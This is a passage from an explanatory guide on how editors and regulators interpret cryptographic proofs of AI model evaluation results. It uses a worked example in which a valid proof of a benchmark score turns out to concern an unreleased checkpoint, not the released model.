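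A live demonstration may persuade an editor more than a formula. The expert can show the verifier accepting the proof, change one word of the model's answer, and show the verifier rejecting the altered version. The demonstration is honest, but it can lead the editor to believe more than was proved. The article should follow the proved statement closely: "An independent expert confirmed that a model with this fingerprint gave this answer." The newspaper needs separate evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the company's chatbot before it can write "the company's chatbot gave this answer".

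### A valid proof about the wrong model

Suppose the company's test system already makes proofs, and an employee passes one to a regulator. It shows a score of 62 on the 100 tasks under the published settings. His covering note says that the released model earned this score, so the company's figure of 31 is false. The regulator's staff go through the seven steps:

| Step | What the staff find |
|---|---|
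| Read the statement | Weights that match the enclosed commitment solve 62 of the 100 listed tasks |
| Get the commitment independently | The public register lists a different commitment for the released model |
| Build the verifier | They build two from reviewed source code |
| Run it | Both accept the proof and reject altered copies |
| Check coverage | The proof covers every answer, and the task list and settings match the public report; a timestamp places the proof five weeks before release |
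| Compare with the allegation | The word "released" has no support |
| Seek the missing parts | The company's records match the commitment to a checkpoint from before it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests |

The proof is valid, and the employee may have sent it in good faith, but it doesn't contradict the 31 because the company never released that checkpoint.

The mismatch in the second step doesn't clear the company either. The register might contain an error, or the company might be serving a different model from the one it registered, so the staff still need an evaluator to test the model that customers use. More proofs from the old checkpoint would provide no information about the released model's score.
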